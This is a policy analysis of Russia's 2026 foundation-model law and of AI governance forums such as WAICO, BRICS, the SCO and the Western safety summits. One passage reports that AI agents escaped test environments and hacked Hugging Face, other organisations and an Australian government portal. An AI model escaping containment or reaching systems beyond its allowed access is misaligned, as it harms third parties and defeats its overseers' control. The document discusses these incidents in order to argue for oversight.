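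#### What the law requires

The law has only thirteen articles and applies to large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), it defines these as models that perform many kinds of intellectual task at a human level or above, serve as a basis for other software, and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The definition covers ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek, GigaChat and YandexGPT. It doesn't cover a bank's program for assessing borrowers, although the Gaidar Institute points out that errors in such a program can affect people's property.

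Within this group the law creates two special categories, sovereign and national models. Developers choose whether to apply for either status.

| | Sovereign model | National model | Other large models, including foreign ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian-controlled company, at every stage | Russian-controlled company, which determines the essential characteristics | Any company |
| Foreign components | No | Yes, under an open licence | Yes |
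| Location of processing and data | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | No requirement in this law |
| Check against Russian law and traditional values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer's safety duties | Security measures, operating rules, technical documentation | Security measures, operating rules, technical documentation | None in this law |
| Free use of lawfully accessible copyright works for training | Yes | Yes | No |

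The law firms differ slightly on what Russian control means. Pepeliaev Group puts it at more than 50% of the votes at a general meeting, while Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, put it at 50% or more of the capital. A company owned equally by Russian and foreign partners could meet the second definition but not the first.

Developers who meet these conditions can get state support, including money and guarantees. According to Mail.ru, they may also train models on data from federal and regional information systems, on terms the government must agree with a security body.

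The most powerful provision lets the government specify where only sovereign or national models may operate. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect the government to start with state information systems, but it could extend the list. Foreign models remain legal elsewhere. Organisations already using a foreign model on 1 March 2027 may keep it until September 2032, even where the restriction applies, if they process and store the data in Russia.

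The law is weak as a safety law. Its safety duties depend on whether the developer wants Russian status, and hardly at all on what the model can do. The developer of a foreign model with more dangerous abilities than GigaChat has no safety duties as long as the model stays out of the reserved fields. The Gaidar Institute contrasts this with the European Union, where riskier systems face stricter requirements. It also notes that the Russian law places no safety duties on services that offer models to the public. Platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people label AI content, but nobody has to use the label. The authorities have not yet set any penalties. Putin's November proposals on agents and insurance would fill some of these gaps.

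### Who makes the policy

RTVI reports that under the law, the president approves the national AI strategy, while the government decides what support to give and which fields to reserve for Russian models. In February 2026 Putin created the commission that will now redraft the strategy. Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) quotes the decree, which tasks the commission with making AI policy more effective in the economy, social services and public administration.

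In April the president met ministers and the heads of technology companies in the Kremlin. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he demanded that the whole cycle of developing and training foundation models take place without regard to foreign software libraries, and participants also linked AI to national defence. Three months later he signed a law that allows foreign components in its national category. The people who have to build the systems still seem to influence the result, even when the president sets an ambitious aim.

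The digital ministry wrote the first draft of the law and will be the main regulator if the government adopts a resolution it has published. Some officials, however, think that control has already gone too far. The economy ministry, which coordinates thirteen AI research centres and their foreign contacts, complains in its slides that other parts of the state are slowing research down with proposals to certify every AI model and a 70-day approval process for foreigners who join Russian projects.

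The Foreign Ministry defends the Russian position in negotiations. Its diplomats can hardly promise other countries more than domestic policy allows, and under that policy, Moscow decides the safety requirements.

Sberbank is a bank that also develops GigaChat, belongs to the AI Alliance and hosts the conference where the president announces AI policy. Putin's spokesman said that the president was briefed for an hour and a half on AI in Russia and abroad during a visit to Sberbank's headquarters in November 2025 (Interfax, *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world*, 2025). The next day the spokesman said that Putin does not use AI in his own work (TASS, *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*). Putin therefore depends on advisers for his view of the technology, and Sberbank, which hosted the briefing, gains directly when the state favours domestic models.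 Its commercial interest matches the sovereignty argument, though this does not show that Sberbank wrote the policy.

### Sovereignty and censorship

The main criticism of the Russian position is that a government that controls a country's AI models can also control the information its citizens get from them. Critics argue that "sovereignty" therefore protects the state from its own people at least as much as from foreign powers.

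The developer of every sovereign or national model needs confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Putin approved a list of these values by decree in November 2022. It includes patriotism, a strong family and historical memory, but also human rights and freedoms. Nobody has yet explained how to measure a model against them. The Gaidar Institute warns that developers cannot tell in advance whether their models will be approved, and that the officials who decide, who have not yet been named, will have wide discretion and opportunities for corruption.

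The other half of the check, compliance with Russian legislation, may restrict answers more. That legislation includes 2022 laws against "discrediting" the armed forces and against what it calls propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations. Under a strict reading, a model that gave a frank account of the war in Ukraine could fail on legal grounds alone.

The criticism also applies to how people get access to models. At AI Journey, Putin proposed that phones sold in Russia offer a choice of AI apps, including Russian ones. The Moscow Times, cited by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, describes this as an extension of the existing practice of preinstalling Russian software.

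Russia replies that no model is neutral. American and Chinese developers also decide what their models will and will not say, and Chinese rules require AI content to respect "core socialist values". Putin presents the choice of apps as a benefit to citizens, who might otherwise find only a foreign one on their phones. Officials can also point out that the law does not ban foreign models and that its principles include human rights and respect for free will, as Sibnet reports.

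Some of this is convincing. Every developer does shape its model's answers, and Russians who can compare several models are better off than those with only one. But if no model is neutral, people should have many to choose from. The lack of neutrality does not justify having the state examine models for their values and reserve parts of the economy for those that pass. The law's mention of rights also gives citizens no way to challenge what a model leaves out.

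The treatment of Chinese models makes the official argument harder to accept at face value. ČT24 reports that Russian firms widely use the open Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) claims that almost all the major Russian systems build on foreign ones. The law allows foreign components in national models, and the Gaidar Institute says developers may train even sovereign models on foreign data.

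This protects Russian firms from being cut off by a foreign supplier, because no foreign company can switch off a model that a Russian firm has downloaded. It does little to keep out foreign values, which come with the model. The law therefore relies almost entirely on the official check to deal with those values, and that check is also the part of the law most open to use as censorship.

The government still has to approve the procedure for the check, and developers' duties begin only in March 2027, so it is not yet known how far the check will restrict answers. China's 2025 standards at least list the risks they cover, so outsiders can see what the authorities want to keep out. If the Russian government publishes similar criteria, other states will be able to judge how much of what it calls "safety" is about accidents and attacks and how much is about opinions.

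## China, BRICS and the other non-Western forums

The Russian government can set requirements for AI models at home alone, but it needs partners if it wants other countries to accept its approach. It works mainly with China and within two groups, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). The SCO is a security and economic group of ten states, which China, Russia and four Central Asian countries founded in 2001. Governments in these forums describe the problem of AI in very similar words, but their interests differ much more, and some of them also have close technology ties with the United States.

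### The shared case

Governments in these forums commonly argue that AI could help poorer countries improve health care and schools, so access to it is a matter of fairness between nations. They also argue that a monopoly would leave everyone else with products and rules that others had designed. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become the exclusive domain of a few countries and companies unless governments cooperated, TASS reports. These governments conclude that every state should help write the rules.

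The argument also has support outside Russia and China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made nearly the same case in Shanghai a year later, saying that such a technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Its premise about concentration is accurate, but China is one of the handful. According to Xinhua's own article, China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion dollars) in 2025, and the country had more than 6,200 AI companies. The conclusion also offers poorer states less than they need, because a government with an equal say over the rules can still lack the computing power to run a model.

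China and Russia set out their shared position on AI governance in a joint statement that Xi Jinping and Putin signed in Moscow on 8 May 2025. According to China Daily's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), the two presidents wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with respect for national sovereignty and each country's laws. They said that AI should not become a tool for certain countries to maintain hegemony, and they opposed malicious disruption of the AI industry's supply chains.

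Both complaints are about the United States. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that the US government put China's Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security. The American chipmaker Nvidia later reported that it was effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-centre computing by the end of its 2026 financial year.

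The practical part of the joint statement mostly concerns Chinese projects. Russia praised a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which the UN General Assembly had adopted unanimously. It also offered to work through a Chinese-backed group of states at the UN and a China–BRICS centre for AI cooperation. The two governments promised to support each other's conferences (the World AI Conference in Shanghai and Russia's Global Digital Forum). China supplied most of the institutions and Russia agreed to take part in them, as it did again a year later with WAICO.

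### How WAICO came about

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these forums based on a treaty devoted to AI. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, traces the organization to the Global AI Governance Initiative that China proposed in 2023. WAICO builds on two of that initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the idea of AI as a global public good under the United Nations.

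Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government presented a white paper on global governance. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that preparations for the organisation were speeding up at the time.

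Meanwhile, events in Washington helped the Chinese case. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that the United States applied its export controls to the two Anthropic models on 12 June. Until then, the American restrictions had mainly concerned chips and the machines that make them. Now a foreign company could lose access to a finished model it used over the internet.

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai about five weeks later, on 16 July. Official accounts differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, while TASS and РИА Новости name Maksut Shadayev, the minister of digital development. РИА Новости adds that the Russian government had chosen Shadayev to sign, so the Russian version is more likely to be right. The Chinese ministry may have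 listed the most senior guest from each country.

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Several sent only an ambassador, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total had reached 38.

Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows an intention to join, and each state then accepts the treaty under its own law. The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, in a decision published by Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and would now work to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The Russian government followed on 18 November with a resolution instructing its foreign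 ministry to notify China, Вести.ru reports. China is the treaty's depositary, which means it keeps the original and records who has accepted it.

Клерк.ру reports that the Russian resolution and the agreement both took effect on 26 November. That date probably applies only to the resolution, because Guo described the organisation as still in preparation on 9 November, and few other signatories would have had time to complete their own procedures by the end of the month.

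### What WAICO can do

WAICO has two main organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC reported in August 2026 that the members were still settling its leadership.

Much will depend on the Council's voting rules. If every member has to agree, any of them can block a standard, including a small state that fears dependence on Chinese suppliers. Under majority voting, the outcome would depend on governments with little AI industry of their own and good reasons to stay on friendly terms with Beijing. Neither system would put much pressure on China, because it hosts the organisation and has far more technology to offer than any other member.

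According to SESEC, WAICO's work falls into three areas. It is meant to make AI more accessible to developing countries through training, joint research and exchanges, to match countries that need AI systems with countries and companies that can supply them, and to help the United Nations carry out its digital and development goals. Russian reports emphasize common technical standards and open-source software more.

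SESEC's list differs in emphasis from Ma's 2025 list, which put drafting guidelines first. The change probably made recruiting members easier, since free training costs a government nothing, while ethical guidelines might restrict what it does with AI at home. The agreement still mentions safe, ethical and trustworthy AI as an aim, but the three priorities include no duty to test a model or report an accident.

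Xi made the first concrete offer the day after the signing. He said China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over the next five years, and open centres for applying AI with groups such as BRICS, the SCO and the African Union. If the places went only to the other 37 signatories, each would receive fewer than thirty a year. That could help a small digital ministry a lot but would hardly change a country's position in AI.

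Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited by Financial Express divide a country's power in AI into access to chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. China can share finished models, because its companies release many of them for anyone to download, and it can use WAICO to work on standards. It can help much less with chips, which it struggles to obtain for itself, so a member that joined WAICO hoping to escape dependence on American hardware would have to wait.

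WAICO could have its most lasting influence through standards. Officials in Zambia, a founding member, might train on Chinese models, buy systems through the matching service and write their procurement rules around the same technical formats. Changing supplier later would then mean retraining staff and rebuilding software, even though nobody had forced them to adopt a Chinese standard. SESEC compares this pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, but leaves open whether members will get real choice or end up with Chinese-led standards in practice.

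The Business Times argues that the West is too quick to dismiss WAICO as a show, because the organisation does not need official authority to shape how people use AI around the world. This is plausible, but it depends on China spending money on the organisation after the ceremony, and that spending had barely begun when China ratified the agreement.

Chinese officials say that WAICO does not compete with the United Nations. China Daily's *Envoy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Li Song, China's ambassador to the UN organisations in Vienna, called the United Nations the "main channel" for AI governance. Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. SESEC, by contrast, sees it as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules. These descriptions could both turn out to be right. WAICO would supplement the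 United Nations by training officials and matching buyers with sellers, since the UN does little of either for AI. It would also become a caucus if its members started to agree on positions in Shanghai before negotiating in New York or Geneva.

### Who joined, and what Russia hopes to gain

Of the 29 original signatories, ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The rest include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) counts six post-Soviet RCC members among the signatories, which gives the organisation a Eurasian core.

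A Chinese centre for scientific exchange, cited by SESEC, estimates that the first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By UN figures, their share of the world's population is closer to two fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the signatories' combined population. As expected, no G7 or EU state has signed, but neither have the BRICS members India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates.

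Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, gave the clearest explanation of why a middle-sized country would sign. In remarks published by the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, he said that nations now compete for talent, computing power and data, and for the chance to shape international rules. He saw WAICO as a move "from declarations to practical collaboration" and wanted to ensure that regulation did not hold back innovation. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also in Shanghai, said WAICO could become a leading international institution.

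Russia's stated hopes are more commercial. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that membership would help promote Russian products and expertise on foreign markets and strengthen dialogue on technology. He added that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models, so it can share its experience as well as learn from others.

Russia's hope of exporting AI looks optimistic. WAICO encourages open-source software, and Chinese companies already give away strong open models, which Russian firms use too. A ministry in Africa or South-East Asia that wants a cheap system under its own control can download one of these models. Russian suppliers would need to offer something else, perhaps better Russian-language abilities for Central Asia or experience of running public services under sanctions.

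Russia has more to gain politically. It has no part in the Western summits on military AI, and sanctions cut it off from much Western technology, so a seat in a treaty organisation with dozens of members shows that it is not isolated. It also gets a say in technical standards that its own companies will probably have to follow if they build on Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova has described AI as an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing, which suggests that Russia values its relationship with China at least as much as the organisation.

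### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

BRICS leaders issued their first separate statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In *Russia in key international institutions*, Ignatov, Larionova and colleagues describe what the leaders agreed and call the statement an unconditional achievement. They work at a Russian state academy and wrote the study on a state assignment, so praise is to be expected.

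The statement has four guiding principles:

1. Multilateralism, legal regulation and digital sovereignty.
2. Fair competition and transparent regulation of markets, in line with national law and the international agreements that apply.
3. Fairness and sustainable development.
4. Ethical, reliable and responsible AI.

The leaders named areas for joint action under each principle. They hoped to reduce the inequality that arises when a few people control AI and to prevent new forms of technological dependence.

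The first two principles leave most decisions with national governments. All the principles are compatible as long as nobody proposes a binding rule. A common rule on AI, such as a limit on face recognition in public places, would restrict what each member may do on its own territory, and any member could object to it on the grounds of digital sovereignty.

In December 2025, Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister who prepares BRICS summits for Moscow, said that no common BRICS rules on AI had taken shape and that it was too early to speak of a unified framework, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*. Members were trying to bring their national positions closer together. He still called the Rio statement a milestone, and said the group wanted AI governance to rest on national legislation, sovereignty, data protection and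 human rights, with the United Nations as coordinator.

Ryabkov has good reason to present BRICS as united, so his admission is stronger evidence than a similar remark from a Western critic. The admission also suits Russia, because a binding BRICS standard might well follow Chinese practice or Brazilian ideas about rights and leave the Russian government less freedom to write its own law.

Ignatov and colleagues report that BRICS members fulfilled 83% of the main commitments from their 2024 summit, compared with an average of 77% for 2011–2023. Members seem to take summit promises fairly seriously, although a promise to support responsible AI is much easier to fulfil than one that requires a country to change its law.

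The SCO's leaders have gone a little further on standards. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes a text in which they agreed to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards more closely while respecting national sovereignty. Members may fund each other's AI projects "on a voluntary basis", partly through a consortium of their banks. They also want international regulation of AI to balance development and security.

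India belongs to the SCO, which decides by consensus, so it accepted this text. But it has stayed out of WAICO, which has very similar aims. Indian leaders evidently distinguish between coordinating standards in a group where they have a veto and joining a new organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

### Russia's own alliances

Russia has also tried to build coalitions that it leads. At the AI Journey conference in December 2024, Putin announced the AI Alliance Network, which was to unite national AI associations and development bodies from BRICS and other interested countries. Its name is very similar to that of the AI Alliance, the Russian developers' association. On 28 May 2026, Putin announced an international AI alliance, but it is unclear whether he meant a new organisation or a further stage of the network.

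Unlike WAICO, the network was designed for industry associations, which can share data, organise joint research and recommend good practice to companies but cannot accept obligations for their governments. A Chinese or Indian association can work with Russian colleagues without its government taking a position on Russia, which makes participation easier but less politically valuable to Moscow. Russia's decision to join WAICO as well suggests that it does not expect its own alliances to serve the same purpose.

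### How the Chinese forums discuss risk

The World AI Conference is far larger than Valdai and focuses on AI, which is one of several subjects at Valdai. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers. Eleven participants had won a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or a Fields Medal. Valdai had 140 participants in 2025.

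The scientists who attend influence which dangers are discussed. At the 2025 conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could escape human control, supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks. Companies, however, attend mainly to sell their products. At the 2026 conference, Huawei presented a system that links many chips to train large models.

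Xi spoke only briefly about AI risk in 2026. According to InfoCom, he called for greater awareness of the dangers and for AI to remain under human control. Putin made a similar point at Valdai, insisting that a person must make the final decisions. Xi also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can refer both to keeping AI under control and to objections to American export controls.

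The Global AI Governance Initiative has the same two sides. The text, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission, mentions risks that are hard to predict and asks states to give equal weight to development and security. Neither Xi nor the initiative mentioned the cultural fears that made headlines at Valdai. Chinese leaders worry about harmful content too, but they present AI abroad mainly as an opportunity, perhaps because China has much more AI to offer than Russia does.

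Two other Chinese forums have more in common with parts of Putin's speech. The World Internet Conference, which has met in Wuzhen since 2014, is associated with the idea that each state should govern its own part of the internet. Its participants tend to treat AI as a question of who controls information, as Putin did when he warned about algorithms that someone else has tuned. In 2023 the conference also issued a report on responsible generative AI.

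The Xiangshan Forum in Beijing brings together defence officials and military scholars, so they discuss AI in terms of weapons and relations between armed forces. Putin's story about Petrov and the false alarm would have suited that audience. Chinese organisers hold separate forums for subjects that Putin combined in one evening. This allows more specialised discussion, but it also makes it easier to keep military risks out of the optimistic event in Shanghai.

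### Whether the forums form a bloc

To form a bloc, states would need to take common positions and give up rival partnerships to defend them. A first test is which of these forums they have joined. The table shows membership in August 2026, after the first 37 states had signed the WAICO agreement.

| State | BRICS | SCO | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Member | Member | Signatory and host |
| Russia | Member | Member | Signatory |
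| India | Member | Member | Outside |
| Brazil | Member | Outside | Signatory |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | Partner | Outside |
| Saudi Arabia | Partner | Partner | Outside |
| Oman | Outside | Outside | Signatory |

Every SCO member except India had signed the agreement, along with seven of the ten BRICS members that Ignatov and colleagues list. The SCO states therefore come closest to a bloc on AI. Most of them border China or Russia and trade heavily with both.

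India, by contrast, joined Pax Silica in February 2026, an American-led partnership on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Financial Express describes it as WAICO's counterpart. Like China, India wants developing countries to have a larger voice, but it has a disputed border with China and needs American chips. It can argue for that larger voice in BRICS without helping China build WAICO.

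Brazil signed the WAICO agreement and hosted the summit that produced the BRICS statement, but it is also negotiating to join the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Global Partnership on AI is based on the OECD's AI principles, and SESEC sees WAICO as the partnership's counterpart for developing countries. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, which makes sense for a country that wants training from China, investment from the West and a chance to be heard in each.

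The Gulf states are divided over WAICO. Oman was a founding signatory, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. The Emirates have money and energy for AI that few developing countries can match, and they are building large data centres with American companies and American chips. Cheap training is of little use to them, and joining a Chinese-led body could complicate the supply of those chips.

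Georgia's signature is hard to explain as loyalty to a Russian–Chinese camp, because the country fought a war with Russia in 2008, still has no diplomatic relations with it and is officially a candidate for European Union membership. However, its government has moved closer to China in recent years.

In tax policy, BRICS members have already had to choose between a common declaration and their other commitments. According to Ignatov and colleagues, the group supports a UN convention on international tax. But most of its members, including China, India, Brazil and the Emirates, have joined the OECD's instruments against tax avoidance. The Russian researchers think real influence over tax rules is unlikely to move to the UN. BRICS members could treat AI the same way, supporting UN leadership in joint statements while following whichever standards their main suppliers and customers use.

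## The Western-led summits and treaties, and the American refusal of global rules

The G7 and EU states, which have stayed out of WAICO, have mostly discussed AI at a series of summits that Britain began in 2023 and in a few institutions that formed around the summits. The United States helped build these under President Biden but has opposed global rules on AI since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so Western countries no longer share a single position.

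### Why European and allied governments want common rules

The argument for international cooperation starts from the fact that a model built in one country can do harm in another. The French presidency's declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and concludes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, likewise said in September 2026 that effective safeguards will need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

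Recent accidents have made the argument more concrete. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal. The Australian government had no say in how the American company tested them.

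Australia's prime minister was one of 22 leaders who endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want companies to test models before releasing them and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a defined threshold.

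AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for binding measures, but the statement is not binding and does not set the thresholds. Although it has Western origins, its signatories include the leaders of South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, and of Kazakhstan, which has also signed the WAICO agreement. Hindustan Times does not name Russia among the signatories, and the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch.

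Harm that crosses borders gives governments a good reason to test models together and warn each other about incidents. The case for binding law also depends on the claim that companies under competitive pressure will not keep voluntary promises. The accidents are some evidence for this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. But a law might not have prevented the accidents, because the companies seem to have misjudged their own safeguards and an inspector might have made the same mistake.

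### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections from some members of his party. He argued that serious talks had to involve the leading AI powers. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Ukraine signed it, and Russia took no part in the summit.

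South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help make chemical weapons or to evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign. More than two years later, the Call for Control asked governments to meet when a system crosses such thresholds, but nobody had yet agreed on what they should be.

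In February 2025 France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris. Its declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and the environment. About sixty states and organisations signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The British government objected instead that the text was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security.

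India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's seven headings, which include democratising AI resources, economic growth, AI for science and training people. Only "secure and trusted AI" is mainly about safety. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the contents as voluntary principles. The organisers evidently hoped that many countries would adopt the text. A revised draft, attached for European delegations to the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), left the number of countries blank. Eighty-eight countries and organisations adopted the declaration, and three more joined later.

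| Summit | Main texts | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on frontier risks, 29 parties | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement, 28 parties; promises by 16 companies | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, about 60 parties | Refused | Signed | Did not sign |
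| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on benefits and access, 91 parties | Signed | Signed | Signed |

As more countries signed, the declarations committed them to less, partly by design. Many developing countries thought the first summits had dwelt on the fears of rich states, and India wanted to discuss what AI could do for everyone else. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the summit would help middle powers shape the technology and keep a few American and Chinese companies from collecting all the benefits. It describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

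#### Russia's place in the series

The host country explains Russia's place in the summits at least as well as the subject does. Britain, South Korea and France had all imposed sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, while India had not and remains a close partner of Russia. New Delhi was therefore the first summit in the series whose declaration Russia signed.

Signing the declaration required very little of Russia. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) includes respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's principles, and much of the rest resembles what Russia had already accepted in the BRICS statement of 2025. Nothing in the seven headings would have required a change to the Russian AI law that followed in July. The list of signatories shows that Russia will join a text alongside the United States, Britain and France if the host is friendly and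 the text leaves it free to act as it likes, and that those governments will sign alongside Russia. It does not show that Russia had come round to the Bletchley view of frontier risk.

#### The return of safety

The governments most worried about frontier AI acted before the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in 2027. The Call for Control appeared seven months after the New Delhi summit. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes his three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more accountability for developers.

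The resulting Paris Call is more detailed than either of the last two summit declarations. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers will disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. Evaluators are to look for malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. Seven companies took part. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, but also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

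British and Japanese leaders supported the meeting but wanted different things from it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. This would bring frontier safety into a forum that includes Russia, which Britain cannot easily exclude. Sanae Takaichi of Japan wanted more exchange on how to assess risks, but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

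### Shared testing and shared science

The summits also led to technical work that continues between meetings. Around the time of Bletchley, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that examines frontier models, and other countries copied the idea. An international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

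The institutes run joint exercises in which several teams give the same model the same tests, sometimes in different languages, and compare results. They have found that small differences in method can change a model's score. This matters for any future agreement because two governments cannot enforce a common threshold if one measures a model as above it and the other as below.

In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. This makes it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and the name accurately describes the joint tests. Neither China nor Russia is a member. Russia's new law has Russian authorities check sovereign and national models, so those checks may develop with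 little connection to the methods the network is developing.

The International AI Safety Report came from Bletchley, where governments agreed to commission a common account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. About a hundred experts write it, and advisers nominated by some thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD comment on the drafts. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept its findings without accepting any particular rule.

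China has nominated an adviser to the Bengio report, but Russia has not. The UN's new Scientific Panel has a similar task and a broader mandate from all member states, but the Bengio report began more than two years earlier and already has a large staff of writers who know the subject. The two could easily duplicate each other's work. They could also disagree in public, which would give a government that dislikes both an excuse to wait.

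### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty from this group of states is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Biden administration, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Signing does not bind a state, and the convention takes effect only once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

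Parties promise that the use of AI by their public authorities, and by companies acting for those authorities, will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. More specifically, they must:

- identify and reduce the risks of AI systems before and during their use;
- make sure people can complain and obtain a remedy if a system seriously affects their rights;
- tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine;
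- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

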